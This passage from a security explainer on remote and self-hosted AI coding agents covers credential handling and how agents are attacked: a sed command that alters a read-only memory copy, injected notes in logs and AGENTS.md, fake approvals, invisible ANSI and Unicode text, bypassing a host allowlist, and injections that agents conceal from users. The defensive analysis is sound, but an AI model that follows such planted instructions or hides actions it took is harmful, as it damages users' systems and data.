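The first row could be a serious problem for a company without security staff. If an attacker adds to the image a program that copies every command's output, Anthropic still receives the same results. The firewall also matters more, because without limits on outgoing traffic, that program can send the copies anywhere.

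Customers also lose some of the protection described above. A self-hosted session accepts memory stores but not GitHub repositories, so customers can't use the repository feature to get Anthropic's Git proxy. For self-hosted sandboxes, skills.cat's *claude api*, a copy of Anthropic's reference material, recommends tools run by the customer's own program as the fallback for vault variables. A customer in a hurry might put a Git token in the sandbox instead, which would recreate the problem that made Anthropic redesign its service.

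There are better ways to do this. The customer can write a tool, such as `push_branch`, keep the token in a program outside the sandbox, and have that program check which repository and branch it is about to change. A hosting company may also provide a proxy. Cloudflare's *Claude Managed Agents* describes one that adds credentials without showing them to the agent and restricts which domains the agent can contact. The customer or its hosting company then holds the token, rather than Anthropic.

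### A read-only memory that a command can change

A memory store is a set of files that an agent can use across sessions. Anthropic hosts it, and the worker puts a copy under `/mnt/memory/` for each session. The customer can attach a store as read-only, which protects the original but not the copy.

Suppose Ana's firm keeps its tax rules in a read-only store, in a file called `tax.md` that gives the rate as 19%. If Claude tries to change the file with the edit tool, the worker refuses. But Claude can also run this shell command:

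`sed -i 's/19%/7%/' /mnt/memory/rules/tax.md`

The command changes the local copy, because it runs with the worker's permissions and the worker has to be able to write the file. When Claude later reads the tax rules in the same session, it finds 7%. Invoices it prepares after that may be wrong, even though the original in the store still has 19%. The worker doesn't upload the change, and Anthropic's service would reject a write made with the session's secret.

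A new session normally starts with a correct copy. In the current session, the false rate remains until someone changes that file in the store, which causes the worker to fetch it again. An attacker could use this to make an injected instruction last. For example, a comment planted in a source file might get Claude to alter its rules, and Claude would then read the altered rules from a place it has reason to trust.

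Anthropic advises customers who need to prevent this to turn off the shell tool and any custom tool that can write to the sandbox's files. That rules out most coding work. For a single important rule, the program that issues the invoices could instead check the rate against a source outside the sandbox.

The worker deletes its copy of the memory when the session ends. If the worker crashes first, the copy stays on the disk, and another session that shares those files could read it. Using a new sandbox for each session and destroying it afterwards avoids this.

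### Do the files stay inside?

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announces self-hosted sandboxes, says that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. The company's June article makes a similar promise about the agent's code and filesystem. But the setup guide says that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic.

If Claude runs `cat src/invoice.py`, the worker opens the file on the customer's server and sends its full contents to Anthropic as the command's output. If Claude reads 30 files to find a bug, Anthropic receives the text of all 30. The promise is therefore accurate about where files are stored and opened, but wrong about the contents of any file the agent prints.

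The text can also remain at Anthropic after the model no longer needs it. When a conversation grows too long, the harness can remove old messages from the prompt, but the session log keeps them so that a harness can fetch them again. Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes isn't eligible for Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement, and Anthropic doesn't offer the service for data covered by HIPAA, the American law on health records. An American hospital can't get around the HIPAA restriction just by running the sandbox on its own server.

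A self-hosted sandbox can still keep data private if a script processes the records on the server and prints little, as with `customers.csv` earlier. The customer has to watch for unexpected output, because an error message may include the record that caused the script to fail.

Anthropic also offers tunnels to MCP servers in private networks. Each tunnel uses an outgoing connection, so the customer doesn't have to expose a database to the internet. The tunnel encrypts traffic and controls who can reach the database, but the agent at Anthropic still receives whatever data the MCP server returns.

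A newer option lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure, and this version can qualify for zero data retention. It would also bring the harness inside the customer's perimeter. But if Anthropic or a cloud provider still hosted the model, the customer would still have to send that host the text in each prompt.

### PlanTwin: planning without reading the files

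PlanTwin, the system by Yu and colleagues mentioned earlier, is designed to keep file contents from a remote model altogether. It is based on the idea that a model can often decide which steps a task needs without reading the files. A program on the customer's side describes the files in general terms, the model makes a plan, and the customer's side carries it out.

Suppose a developer asks for a security review of the login module and a comparison with the payment module. The folder contains the two source files, a file of API keys, and a history with developers' names. The local program identifies each file's purpose. It then removes names, addresses and secrets, replaces exact values with broad ones such as "small" or "recent", and puts the result into a form with fixed fields. The remote model receives a description of two code files (an authentication module and a payment module), something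 that contains secrets, and some links between them.

The model chooses from a list of operations, such as auditing a module or comparing two objects, and can't request `cat` or any other shell command. A local gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real files, and applies the same filtering to the result. Since no text from the files reaches the remote model, an attacker has less chance of planting instructions for it. A malicious file could still mislead the program that classifies it.

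Fixed descriptions can also reveal a lot when combined. Yu and colleagues had an attacker program match a description to one of 15 candidate files. Random guessing was right 6.6% of the time. The program was right 33.5% of the time when it had only the file type, and 94.1% of the time when it had all the tested fields.

PlanTwin therefore gives each object a disclosure budget. Revealing a file's type costs 0.5 points, its role 2 points, and each link to another object 3 points. The gatekeeper adds these up over the whole conversation:

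B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δₜ(o) ≤ τ(o)

Here B(o) is the point total for object o, Δ is the number of points added by what each turn newly reveals, and τ(o) is the object's limit. If the payment module had a limit of 8 points, the gatekeeper could reveal the module's type, its role and one link, for 5.5 points. A second link would bring the total to 8.5, so the gatekeeper would refuse to reveal it. The matching experiment measured the danger without a budget, so it doesn't show how much safer the budget makes a file.

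The main test used 60 invented tasks in ten fields and four remote models. Yu and colleagues scored each plan by how well its operations matched the expected ones. The score is an average of precision (how many chosen operations were right) and recall (how many of the right ones the plan included), with 1 as the best result. They compared PlanTwin with sending the model everything:

| Remote model | Score with full data | Score with PlanTwin | Median time with full data | Median time with PlanTwin |
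| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 66.8 s | 119.6 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 | 14.4 s | 45.2 s |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 16.6 s | 56.1 s |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 | 28.4 s | 63.3 s |

The loss of less than 2.2% reported earlier comes from comparing the full PlanTwin system with versions that had some of the filtering switched off. Compared with sending everything, the loss ranged from about 1% for MiniMax to 17% for Gemini. PlanTwin also took roughly two to three times as long, partly because a small local model had to classify the files. Classifying them with simple rules instead removes nearly all of that extra local work.

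No sensitive items reached the remote model, largely because the fixed form has no place for a password or a line of code. Ordinary redaction with Kimi produced better plans (0.887) but let through 16.5% of the sensitive items overall and 88% of those in the coding tasks. Redaction is clearly a poor choice for source code with keys written into it.

Planning entirely with a local model also disclosed nothing, but the best such model scored only 0.567. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that small local models can't replace a remote one. They tried models with up to nine billion parameters, but a company with suitable servers can run much bigger ones. It could even run Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, and give it the full files without sending them to another company.

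The tests also don't measure whether the code gets written correctly, which is the hardest part of many coding tasks. A plan can correctly include the step "find the rounding error and fix it" without containing the fix. PlanTwin's remote model can't read the function in `src/invoice.py` or write the new line, so a local model or program has to do both. In a longer test, where the budgets carried over from task to task, the average score for all tasks barely changed, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520 as the files used up their points.

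A Managed Agents customer could try something similar by turning off the file and shell tools and giving the agent custom tools that return only counts, categories or test results. This would suit an agent that sorts records or schedules jobs on private data. For an agent that writes code, the customer would probably have to choose which files Anthropic may see and leave the rest out of the sandbox.

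## Moving the whole agent to the remote host: Claude Desktop over SSH

clawssh keeps Claude Code on the user's laptop and sends its commands to another machine. Claude Desktop's SSH sessions do the opposite. They run Claude Code itself on the remote machine, next to the files it works on, and leave only the interface on the user's device.

An organisation (the operator) can deploy Claude Desktop in third-party mode, where a provider it chooses runs the model. The operator gives each device a managed configuration with the provider's address, an inference credential and a policy on what the agent may do. An SSH session sends the credential and the policy to the remote machine, which someone else may administer. The feature is still in beta.

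### Connect, deploy, run, stream

Suppose Ana wants Claude to fix the rounding error in `src/invoice.py` on `devbox`, a Linux server that a client administers. Anthropic describes four steps:

1. Connect: Ana picks `devbox` from a menu. Claude Desktop logs in, usually through the laptop's own SSH program, and asks her for a password or one-time code if the server requires one.
2. Deploy: The app places two programs in her home folder on `devbox`. One is Claude Code, and the other is a helper that starts it and connects it to the app. Installing them takes no root rights, and later sessions reuse them.
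3. Run: The helper starts Claude Code with the inference credential and the operator's policy. Claude Code reads the file, sends its contents to the model's provider, and runs the tests on `devbox`.
4. Stream: Claude's replies and the test output appear on the laptop. If a command needs approval, the question appears there too, and Claude Code waits on the server for Ana's answer.

The agent calls the model from `devbox`, so that server needs its own network route to the provider and has to trust the provider's certificate. Claude Desktop doesn't pass on the laptop's proxy settings. On a client's restricted network, Ana may have to ask for a new firewall rule, which she wouldn't need with clawssh.

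More of the session also stays on the server. Anthropic stores the conversation history on both the user's device and the SSH host. According to Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions in Claude Desktop on 3P*, files the user attaches to a message remain on the host after the session ends. If Ana attached a contract to explain the rounding rules, a copy would stay on the client's server until someone deleted it.

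### The inference credential on the server

Claude Code receives the credential as an environment variable. Anthropic warns that any user or program that can read the process's environment can read the credential, including root and programs running under the same account. If several developers share a `deploy` account, each can read the credentials of the others' sessions.

The agent's shell commands also run under that account, so an injected instruction could expose the credential. The same risk led Anthropic to redesign Managed Agents. A working sandbox might prevent this, but the host may not be running one.

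A thief could use the credential to call the model at the operator's expense. If the credential is a cloud provider's token with wider permissions, the thief could use those too.

Closing the app doesn't remove the credential. If Ana quits Claude Desktop, Claude Code finishes its current turn (its work on her last message) and then sits idle on `devbox` with the credential still in its environment. The process normally keeps running until she reopens, archives or deletes the session, an update replaces it, someone ends it, or the server restarts. On Linux and macOS, the helper shuts down after 30 days without a connection. An administrator who wants the credential gone sooner has to end the process.

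This is why Anthropic recommends credentials that expire, such as those from single sign-on. An intruder who finds a one-hour token three weeks later can't use it, whereas a permanent key would still work. If a token expires during a turn, Claude Desktop gets a new one on the laptop and sends it over SSH. Whatever is needed to renew the token stays on the laptop, but an intruder who is still on the server can read each new token as it arrives.

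Claude Desktop also refuses some kinds of credential for remote sessions. It won't copy a Google service-account key file to the host, for example.

An operator can avoid sending the credential by having a launcher on the host start Claude Code, but the launcher must then supply its own. Using Amazon Bedrock with a named profile also avoids sending a credential, because Claude Code then uses the host's own profile. The host's administrator can still read any credential there, but the operator can give each host a separate one and revoke it after a problem. A device uses the launcher only if its configuration turns it on. Otherwise it starts Claude Code directly, normally with the device's own credential.

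### The list of allowed hosts

In third-party mode, SSH sessions are off until an administrator sets `sshHostAllowlist`, because every host on which a user starts a session receives the credential. The list can contain exact names, addresses and wildcards such as `*.dev.example.com`. A lone `*` lets users choose any host.

The host key check matters more here than for an ordinary login. A server that impersonates `devbox` can't reuse Ana's SSH key, but if she accepts its host key, it could pose as a Linux machine and receive the inference credential. Anthropic tells users to get the real key's fingerprint from the machine itself or its administrator, not over the connection they are checking. Before version 2.9939.0, the app's built-in SSH client skipped this check for hosts reached through a `ProxyCommand`, a setting that names a program to carry the connection.

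Many companies put their servers behind a jump host, an intermediate machine that relays SSH connections. Claude Desktop connects to the jump host first, and the allowlist covers the hosts it connects to. Since version 3.1623.0, the connection fails if the app checks a jump host and doesn't find it on the allowlist.

A jump host only relays encrypted traffic, so it doesn't receive the credential when Ana connects through it. But the allowlist has only one kind of entry, so users can also start sessions on any jump host it includes. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to list only jump hosts where they would also let users run sessions. This may be awkward, because a jump host is often the machine most exposed to the internet.

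The list can also be bypassed, so only network rules can firmly limit where users connect. Claude Desktop checks the host name in the user's SSH settings, but a `ProxyCommand` in the same settings can connect to a different machine. In its instructions for reaching a container, Anthropic acknowledges that allowing the container's name allows whatever the command connects to.

Claude Desktop turns off SSH agent forwarding on the connection that carries the session, even if the user's settings turn it on. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which an agent could use the user's keys to log in to other servers. To use `git push`, the user has to set up a credential on the remote machine, and whoever controls that machine can read that credential too.

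### Work that continues without the laptop

The main advantage is that the agent can keep working without the laptop, whereas closing the lid stops the harness with clawssh. Ana can start a long test run, shut her laptop and take a train while Claude Code reads the results and continues on `devbox`.

While the app is disconnected, the helper keeps the latest output in a 16 MiB buffer and discards older output. After an interruption, Claude Desktop reads the buffered output and loads as much of the missing output as it can from the transcript on the host. If it can't load everything, it notifies the user that some output may be missing.

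When Ana reopens the app after quitting it, recent versions try to rejoin the running process. If that fails, for example after some updates, the app ends the process and starts a new one from the transcript. A finished turn then appears in full, but a turn still in progress stops, and Ana may have to send a message to continue it.

Some servers end all of a user's processes when the user logs out. On those servers, the agent's turn ends when the connection ends, unless the host's administrator makes an exception.

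Even on a server without that rule, some calls still need the laptop:

| What Claude is waiting for | Limit while disconnected |
| --- | --- |
| The user's answer to an ordinary permission prompt | None |
| A check on a file operation, if the operator restricts folders | Up to 10 minutes, then the call fails |
| A check on a tool that the operator has set to `ask` | Up to 10 minutes, then the call fails |
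| A tool from an MCP server on the device | About 30 seconds, then the call fails |

Claude receives the failure as the call's result, and its next call of the same kind waits again. If it tries to read six files one after another, it could spend an hour without reading any of them. A strict file policy therefore removes much of the benefit of running the agent remotely. The user can have the host send an alert when an ordinary permission prompt is waiting, but these ten-minute checks don't trigger it.

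Short-lived credentials cause a similar conflict. While the app is disconnected, it can't renew an expired token, so the turn fails with an authentication error. Anthropic warns that the sign-in for an ordinary Claude account may have only a few minutes left when the laptop disconnects, and advises against relying on such a session overnight. Docker reports that connections to its sandboxes drop when the Anthropic token expires. An operator who needs an overnight run could issue a token that lasts eight hours, if the provider allows it, but a thief could also use it for that long.

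### When the host has its own policy

The operator's policy goes to the host with the credential. Some settings always apply there, but the host's own settings can replace the part of the policy that includes the sandbox rules and read-only folders.

Suppose Ana's company allows shell commands to contact only its package server and makes `/srv/rates` read-only for the agent. The client's administrator then adds a managed settings file for Claude Code on `devbox`. The file contains only a hook, a command that alerts users when Claude finishes. By default, this file replaces the company's sandbox rules and its read-only rule, even though it contains no rules of either kind.

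To keep both policies, the host's administrator has to set `parentSettingsBehavior` to `"merge"` in the host's file. Ana's company can't do this from its own configuration. Even with that setting, the host's values take priority where the two policies conflict, so the client can still turn off the sandbox.

The client has good reason to want final control over its own server, but the default also drops restrictions that the client never objected to. Applying the stricter of the two settings, as OpenClaw does for its gateway and nodes, would be safer when two organisations share a machine.

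A missing package can have the same effect. On Linux, the sandbox needs `bubblewrap` and `socat`. If the remote host lacks either one, Claude Code continues the session without a sandbox, and shell commands can then change files and connect to network hosts outside the operator's limits. On Windows hosts, Claude Code has no sandbox for shell commands.

The host's administrator can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to prevent Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox. This setting also belongs in the host's file. If the operator wants its own policy to apply as well, that file also needs `"merge"`.

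Some Linux systems prevent `bubblewrap` from starting for certain users. If both `bubblewrap` and `socat` are installed on such a system, every sandboxed command fails. Where SELinux (a Linux access-control system) is the cause, Anthropic advises administrators not to install `socat`. The agent then works again, but without a sandbox, unless a setting requires one.

Even a working sandbox covers only part of the agent. Hooks, local MCP servers, and commands typed in the session's terminal run outside it. Those typed commands can change `/srv/rates` even when the read-only rule applies. If nobody should change that folder through Ana's account, the client should use ordinary file permissions.

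### What the status checks can tell the operator

Claude Desktop queries Claude Code on the host to find out whether the sandbox is running and shows the result on a status card. The strongest result is "On · Strict". According to Anthropic, Claude Code reports this status itself, and the app compares only part of the report with the operator's policy. The app doesn't check whether the sandbox allows the right folders, or whether the host's settings have added extra network destinations.

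A second check covers the permission rules. If the operator sent twenty rules and Claude Code lists one of them as managed policy, the check passes, even though the host may have replaced the other nineteen. A failed check produces a warning but doesn't stop the session. It can also send a report to the operator's log collector, but the report doesn't include the host's name, so the operator has to ask the user which machine they were using.

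These checks help find a forgotten package or a conflicting settings file. They can't detect whether an administrator has replaced Claude Code with a version that always gives the expected answer, because independent proof has to come from outside Claude Code.

### MCP servers and their secrets

An SSH session can use MCP servers on both machines. Where a server runs depends on how someone added it, not on which files it is meant to work with:

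| How the server was added | Where it runs | What Claude Desktop sends to the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the operator, as a managed server or in the organisation's plugin folder | Device | Its tools, which Claude Code can call, and their results |
| By the user, in the app's developer settings | Host | The server's command, its arguments and some environment variables |
| In another plugin that the app copies to the host | Host | The plugin's files, including its MCP settings |
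| In Claude Code's configuration on the host | Host | Nothing, because the settings are already there |

A managed server that runs as a program on the device works with the device's files, which can cause confusion. If Ana asks Claude to convert `report.csv` with such a server, the server looks for the file on her laptop, while Claude's other tools look on `devbox`.

When users add their own servers, secrets in the servers' commands can end up on the remote host. Suppose Ana has added a server for her accounting service, with the option `--token=abc123` in its command. In a local session, the token stays on her laptop. When she starts a session on `devbox`, Claude Desktop sends the whole command there. On most Linux systems, every user can see the arguments of running programs, so colleagues with accounts on `devbox` could read the token.

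Environment variables are somewhat safer, since normally only root and the same account can read them. Claude Desktop sends only variables whose names begin with `MCP_` and a few others for logging and similar purposes. A variable called `ACCOUNTS_TOKEN` stays on the laptop, so the server on `devbox` would probably fail. If Ana renames it `MCP_ACCOUNTS_TOKEN` to fix the problem, Claude Desktop sends the secret to the client's server.

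An operator can move a managed server to the host by putting it in a plugin, but the operator's rules for the server's tools don't move with it. Anthropic also warns about secrets in the plugin's `.mcp.json` file, because every device with the plugin and every host on which someone opens a session gets a copy. A server that needs a company-wide password is therefore better left on the device.

### How Codex does it

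Codex can also run its harness on an SSH host, a feature released in alpha in April 2026. *Remote SSH and the App-Server Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the feature to a request, with over 560 votes, from developers who wanted to work on remote files without keeping a local copy.

The main difference is how the credential gets to the host. OpenAI's *Remote connections* tells users to install Codex on the host and sign in there before connecting. The app then starts Codex's app server over SSH. It doesn't need to send a credential for each session because the host already has one, but the host's administrator can presumably read it. A user who works on five servers has to sign in on all five, and should sign out of those no longer in use.

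MCP servers and permissions also come from the host's configuration. This avoids the confusion in Claude Desktop over which machine an MCP server runs on. An operator who wants to set its own limits on a client's server has to put them in the host's configuration, since OpenAI doesn't describe any policy that the app sends to the host.

Users can also control Codex from a phone. The phone connects through OpenAI's relay to a computer running the Codex app, and that computer can connect to an SSH host. Remote access stops if the computer sleeps. For servers without a desktop, *Codex Remote GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental background program that connects the server directly to the relay.

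Hosting companies have begun to automate the setup. Docker's *Connect ChatGPT to a sandbox* describes a sandbox template with the `codex` command already installed. Railway's *Codex Desktop* describes a single command that sets up Codex on Railway's machine, using the sign-in it finds on the user's computer. This saves the user a login, but it also gives Railway's machine access to the user's Codex account, much as Claude Desktop sends its credential to an SSH host.

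## What a compromised host can do to the agent that commands it

Suppose an attacker gains root access to `build`, the test server from the OpenClaw example. They can read every command that arrives at `build` and choose everything that goes back, but they have no login for Ana's laptop, where her gateway runs, or for `billing`, the server with the live invoices. To reach either one, they need something on Ana's side to act on what `build` returns, such as the model, her terminal, a program that copies files, or Ana herself.

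### VS Code Remote-SSH

Developers had a similar problem before they used agents. Remote-SSH, an extension for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), lets them work on another machine while the interface stays on their laptop. Microsoft's *Use the Remote* explains that the extension installs VS Code Server on the remote machine, where most of the user's other extensions also run.

In its description of the *Visual Studio Code Remote* extension, Microsoft advises users to connect only to secure machines that they trust and whose owners they trust. It warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to "execute code on your local machine".

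Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes an authorised test in which the security firm's team broke into a server that was meant to be completely isolated. A developer was working on it through Cursor, an editor based on VS Code that inherits the same extension. The testers found that a malicious extension on the server could make the editor open a terminal on the developer's computer and type commands into it. This worked with the default settings and gave them a path into the internal network. Calif wants the editor to ask the user before a remote extension can do this, but reports that Microsoft has suggested it won't change the VS Code extension.

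Microsoft's warning is accurate, but many people use remote machines because they don't trust what will run there. According to Calif, developers increasingly run AI agents on remote machines to protect their laptops. GitHub (2026) has announced a preview feature in VS Code that runs agent sessions on remote machines over SSH, which may make this more common.

*VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a post on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io, criticises VS Code's server component itself. It compares the component with Tramp, an Emacs editor feature that works through the shell commands already on the remote machine. VS Code instead downloads a program that includes its own copy of Node.js and can browse and edit files, start shells and keep itself running. The post's author would be nervous about this on a development server and "apoplectic" about it on a production server during an incident.

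This criticism is mainly about the safety of the remote machine. The component can't do more there than the SSH account already allows, although it gives the administrator more software to watch. The laptop is exposed because the editor carries out requests from the remote side. A tool that installs nothing on the host, such as clawssh, could still be dangerous if its local side also carried out such requests.

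### Instructions in output and project files

If an agent only sends commands over SSH, the host can't directly request a local terminal, but an attacker who controls the host can still try to get the model to request one. If Ana asks why last night's build failed, the agent might run `tail -50 build.log`, and the attacker can add a false note to the log about a repair the agent needs to make. Because the attacker sees each command, they can tailor the note to the task.

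The planted text can be disguised as trusted data instead of looking like an order. Vaughan (2026) summarises research on such attacks. In one, a GitHub comment contains fake information marking it as a message from the project's maintainer, and the agent runs commands from it. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to attacks of this kind. A compromised host can fake such information even more easily, for example by falsely logging that Ana has approved the repair.

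*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests a similar case in which an agent manages network equipment and the only authorisation for an action is in an untrusted log, ticket or runbook (instructions for operating a system). A harness can avoid relying on the model's judgement here by accepting approvals only through its own interface.

Project instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` are a better place than a log for an attacker to plant text, because the model has more reason to follow them. They also affect later sessions. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests attacks on OpenClaw-like agents and coding agents, treats `AGENTS.md` as one place where an injection can persist.

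Codex can load this file from a remote machine. Ana may have reviewed the version in the shared repository, but `build` can return a different one. If the harness loads the file from her own copy of the repository, the attacker can't change the instructions this way. The model may still open the host's copy later, but its contents then arrive as ordinary command output.

### How often injections succeed

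Studies of prompt injection define a successful attack differently. *INFUSE* (2026) uses a setup close to Ana's, in which an agent runs one shell command per turn in a container and may find planted text in command output, source files or settings. An attack succeeds if, for example, the agent contacts the attacker's server or changes a protected file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with a stricter condition, under which the agent had to take the harmful action and also conceal it. In the competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models in tool use, coding and computer use.

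Anthropic publishes rates in its system cards, which describe its tests of each model. VentureBeat quotes the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* gives the coding results for Opus 4.5 as well. For Opus 5, released in July, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on a general benchmark, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to the security firm Gray Swan.

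| Measured by | Model or agent, and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5, coding, no added safeguards | 1; 200 | 0.7%; 17.5% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 1; 200 | 0%; 0% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
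| Gray Swan's benchmark | Opus 4.8, general test | 1; 15 | 0.5%; 5.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Opus 5, general test | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | 15 | 20.0% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex, 30 cases | One result per case | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code, 30 cases | One result per case | 16.7% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models, three settings | Over 271,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

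The zero for Opus 4.6 in coding is encouraging, but it comes from the model's developer and applies to one set of attacks. *AutoRedClaw* still got 5 of 30 injections past Claude Code, using planted emails, files and web pages. Claude Code and Codex differed by only two cases, which is weak evidence about which is safer. Claude Code also did markedly worse at its ordinary tasks in these tests.

An attacker who controls a host can try again each time the agent sends a command. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older test with strong attacks in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula would give 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some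 cases resisted repeated attacks, but the risk still grew considerably.

The competition's attackers could see the whole conversation. With the harness on Ana's laptop, an attacker on `build` sees only the commands and any data sent with them, which makes the attack harder. But the attacker controls all the output from that host, whereas many tests let the attacker change only one email or file. The attacker may not need to know which model Ana uses, because in the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

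Ana may not be able to tell from the agent's answer that an attack succeeded. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that an injection often leaves no trace in the answer if the agent returns to the user's task afterwards, and developed attacks designed to have this effect. The agent could explain the failed build correctly and not mention the extra command it ran on `billing`. To find that command, Ana would have to check the harness's log, which the attacker can't edit from `build`. The study covered short tasks, and in a longer conversation she might notice the attack later.

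### Control sequences in the terminal

The host's output can also deceive Ana directly. Terminals interpret certain character sequences, which start with an invisible escape character, as commands to change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Programs use them to draw progress bars, for example, but an attacker can use them to make the screen show something different from what the model reads.

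Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested ANSI escape codes on version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, which didn't filter them from MCP tool descriptions or output. One test printed a sentence in white text on a white background. The user couldn't see it, but the model followed it and recommended downloading Python packages from an attacker's server. Other codes covered earlier text with a false report of a clean security scan, or made a link open a different site from the one it displayed. Claude Code has changed a lot since that version, but any harness that prints raw output has the same problem.

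Approval prompts are a particularly useful target for an attacker. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35651 Detail* (2026), OpenClaw versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 let control sequences in a tool's title alter what the user saw in approval prompts and permission logs. A user could therefore approve an action based on false information, and the log might later show the same information.

Terminal output can sometimes run a command on the local machine. iTerm2, a terminal program for the Mac, has an SSH feature that communicates with a helper script on the remote machine through ordinary terminal output. Calif found that iTerm2 also accepted the helper's messages when they came from other text, such as the contents of a text file. iTerm2's replies would then go to the local shell, which could run part of them as a command.

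Besides text on the screen, this attack required a malicious file with a suitable name in the working directory, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail* (2026). Ana might have met both conditions by copying a folder from `build` and opening its `readme.txt` with `cat`. The first stable release with the fix was probably version 3.6.10, from 20 April 2026, according to VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution*. HackingPassion counts seven flaws involving such sequences in iTerm2 in seven years, so this may not be the last.

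Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character before printing tool output. The harness has to do this on Ana's laptop, because the attacker can turn off any filter on `build`. Codex's exec-server sends output in base64, but the harness decodes it, which restores the control characters. The harness should filter the model's replies too, since Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that many models can produce the escape character.

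This filter doesn't remove ordinary injected instructions, and it misses some hidden text. *The Invisible Payload* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Unicode characters that mainstream terminals, chat programs and editors don't display but models still read. An attacker can use them to hide instructions in a tool's description without any escape character. The harness needs to remove or reveal these characters too, ideally before the text reaches Ana or the model.

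### Files that come back from the host

Some agents copy files back from the host after a command, and a poorly written client might use the host's file names without checking them. If Ana requests the `reports` folder, the host could return a file called `../.ssh/config`. The `..` means the folder above, so the client could overwrite her SSH settings. A link inside `reports` that points to another folder could have the same effect. The client should work out where each file will go and reject anything outside the folder Ana chose.

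Displaying a name can also be dangerous. Vulners' *CVE-2026-47090* describes a flaw in Claude HUD, a status display for Claude Code. Versions up to 0.0.12 put the working directory's name into terminal sequences without removing control characters, so the name could contain an attack.

Even a file in the right folder can be dangerous if a program on the laptop runs it automatically. *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor before version 2.5 through which the contents of a Git repository could cause code to run on the user's computer. A tool that keeps a synchronised copy of a project, such as claude-remote, could bring such contents to the laptop without anyone choosing to download them. Ana would be safer opening the copy in a container that has no access to her home folder.

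### Secrets in commands and input

The attacker can steal any useful secret the agent sends to `build` without deceiving anyone. Suppose a test needs data from the invoice database, and the model puts the database password in the command. The attacker can copy the password and, if the network allows it, connect to the database themselves. They no longer need the agent, so ending its session or fixing its permissions won't stop them.

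Standard input, the text a program receives while it runs, is no safer. A false prompt such as `Password for billing:` might trick the agent into entering a password it has seen elsewhere. A false prompt for a one-time code could lead the agent to request the code from Ana. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because `build` is the intended recipient.

The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that VS Code 1.121 intercepts password prompts in the terminal so that agents don't capture or reuse what the user types. This would protect the password from the model, but the program that asks for it still receives it. Ana should therefore give `build` credentials that work only for the test, such as a temporary login for a database with invented invoices. If the agent has forwarded SSH keys on `build`, the attacker can use those too.

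### From the build server to production

Now suppose that one session has access to both `build` and `billing`. Ana asks the agent to find out why the build failed, and the following happens:

| Step | What makes it possible |
| --- | --- |
| The agent reads the log on `build` | Permission to run commands there, which the task requires |
| The log contains a false notice that `billing` needs a repair | The attacker's control of `build` |
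| The model requests the repair command for `billing` | The injection succeeds |
| The gateway sends the command to `billing` | The session's permission to use that server |
| `billing` runs the command | The rights of the agent's account there, and no required approval |

A firewall between the two servers wouldn't block the command, because it comes from Ana's gateway. `billing` recognises the gateway and can't detect that the command originated with `build`. With OpenClaw's default settings, `full` and `off`, `billing` would run it without anyone's approval.

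Removing the session's access to `billing` would make the model's request fail, even if the notice in the log misled the model. Making `build` the default node isn't enough if the model can name another node in its request. Pairing `billing` with a separate gateway is more reliable, because the session investigating the build then has no connection to `billing`.

Read-only access to `billing` would still be dangerous. The false notice could get the agent to read customer records on `billing` and write them to a file on `build` for comparison, which would give the attacker the data. Removing `billing` from the session prevents this as well.

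An attacker may still be able to reach `billing` through the laptop. VPNCentral's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* describes how someone who controls a developer's computer can wait for the developer to connect to a server and then affect what runs there. A researcher demonstrated this on local servers and on virtual machines at Microsoft and Amazon. Combined with the weakness Calif found, this attack could let someone move from `build` to Ana's laptop and then to `billing` without involving a model. Separate agent sessions wouldn't stop that if Ana opened both servers in VS Code on the same laptop.

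### Defences and what they miss

| Defence | What it prevents | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering control characters on the laptop | Hidden text and altered approval prompts | Instructions in ordinary text, and invisible Unicode unless the filter covers it |
| One session per host | Output from `build` directly influencing actions on `billing` | Text that travels through shared memory or that Ana pastes into the other session |
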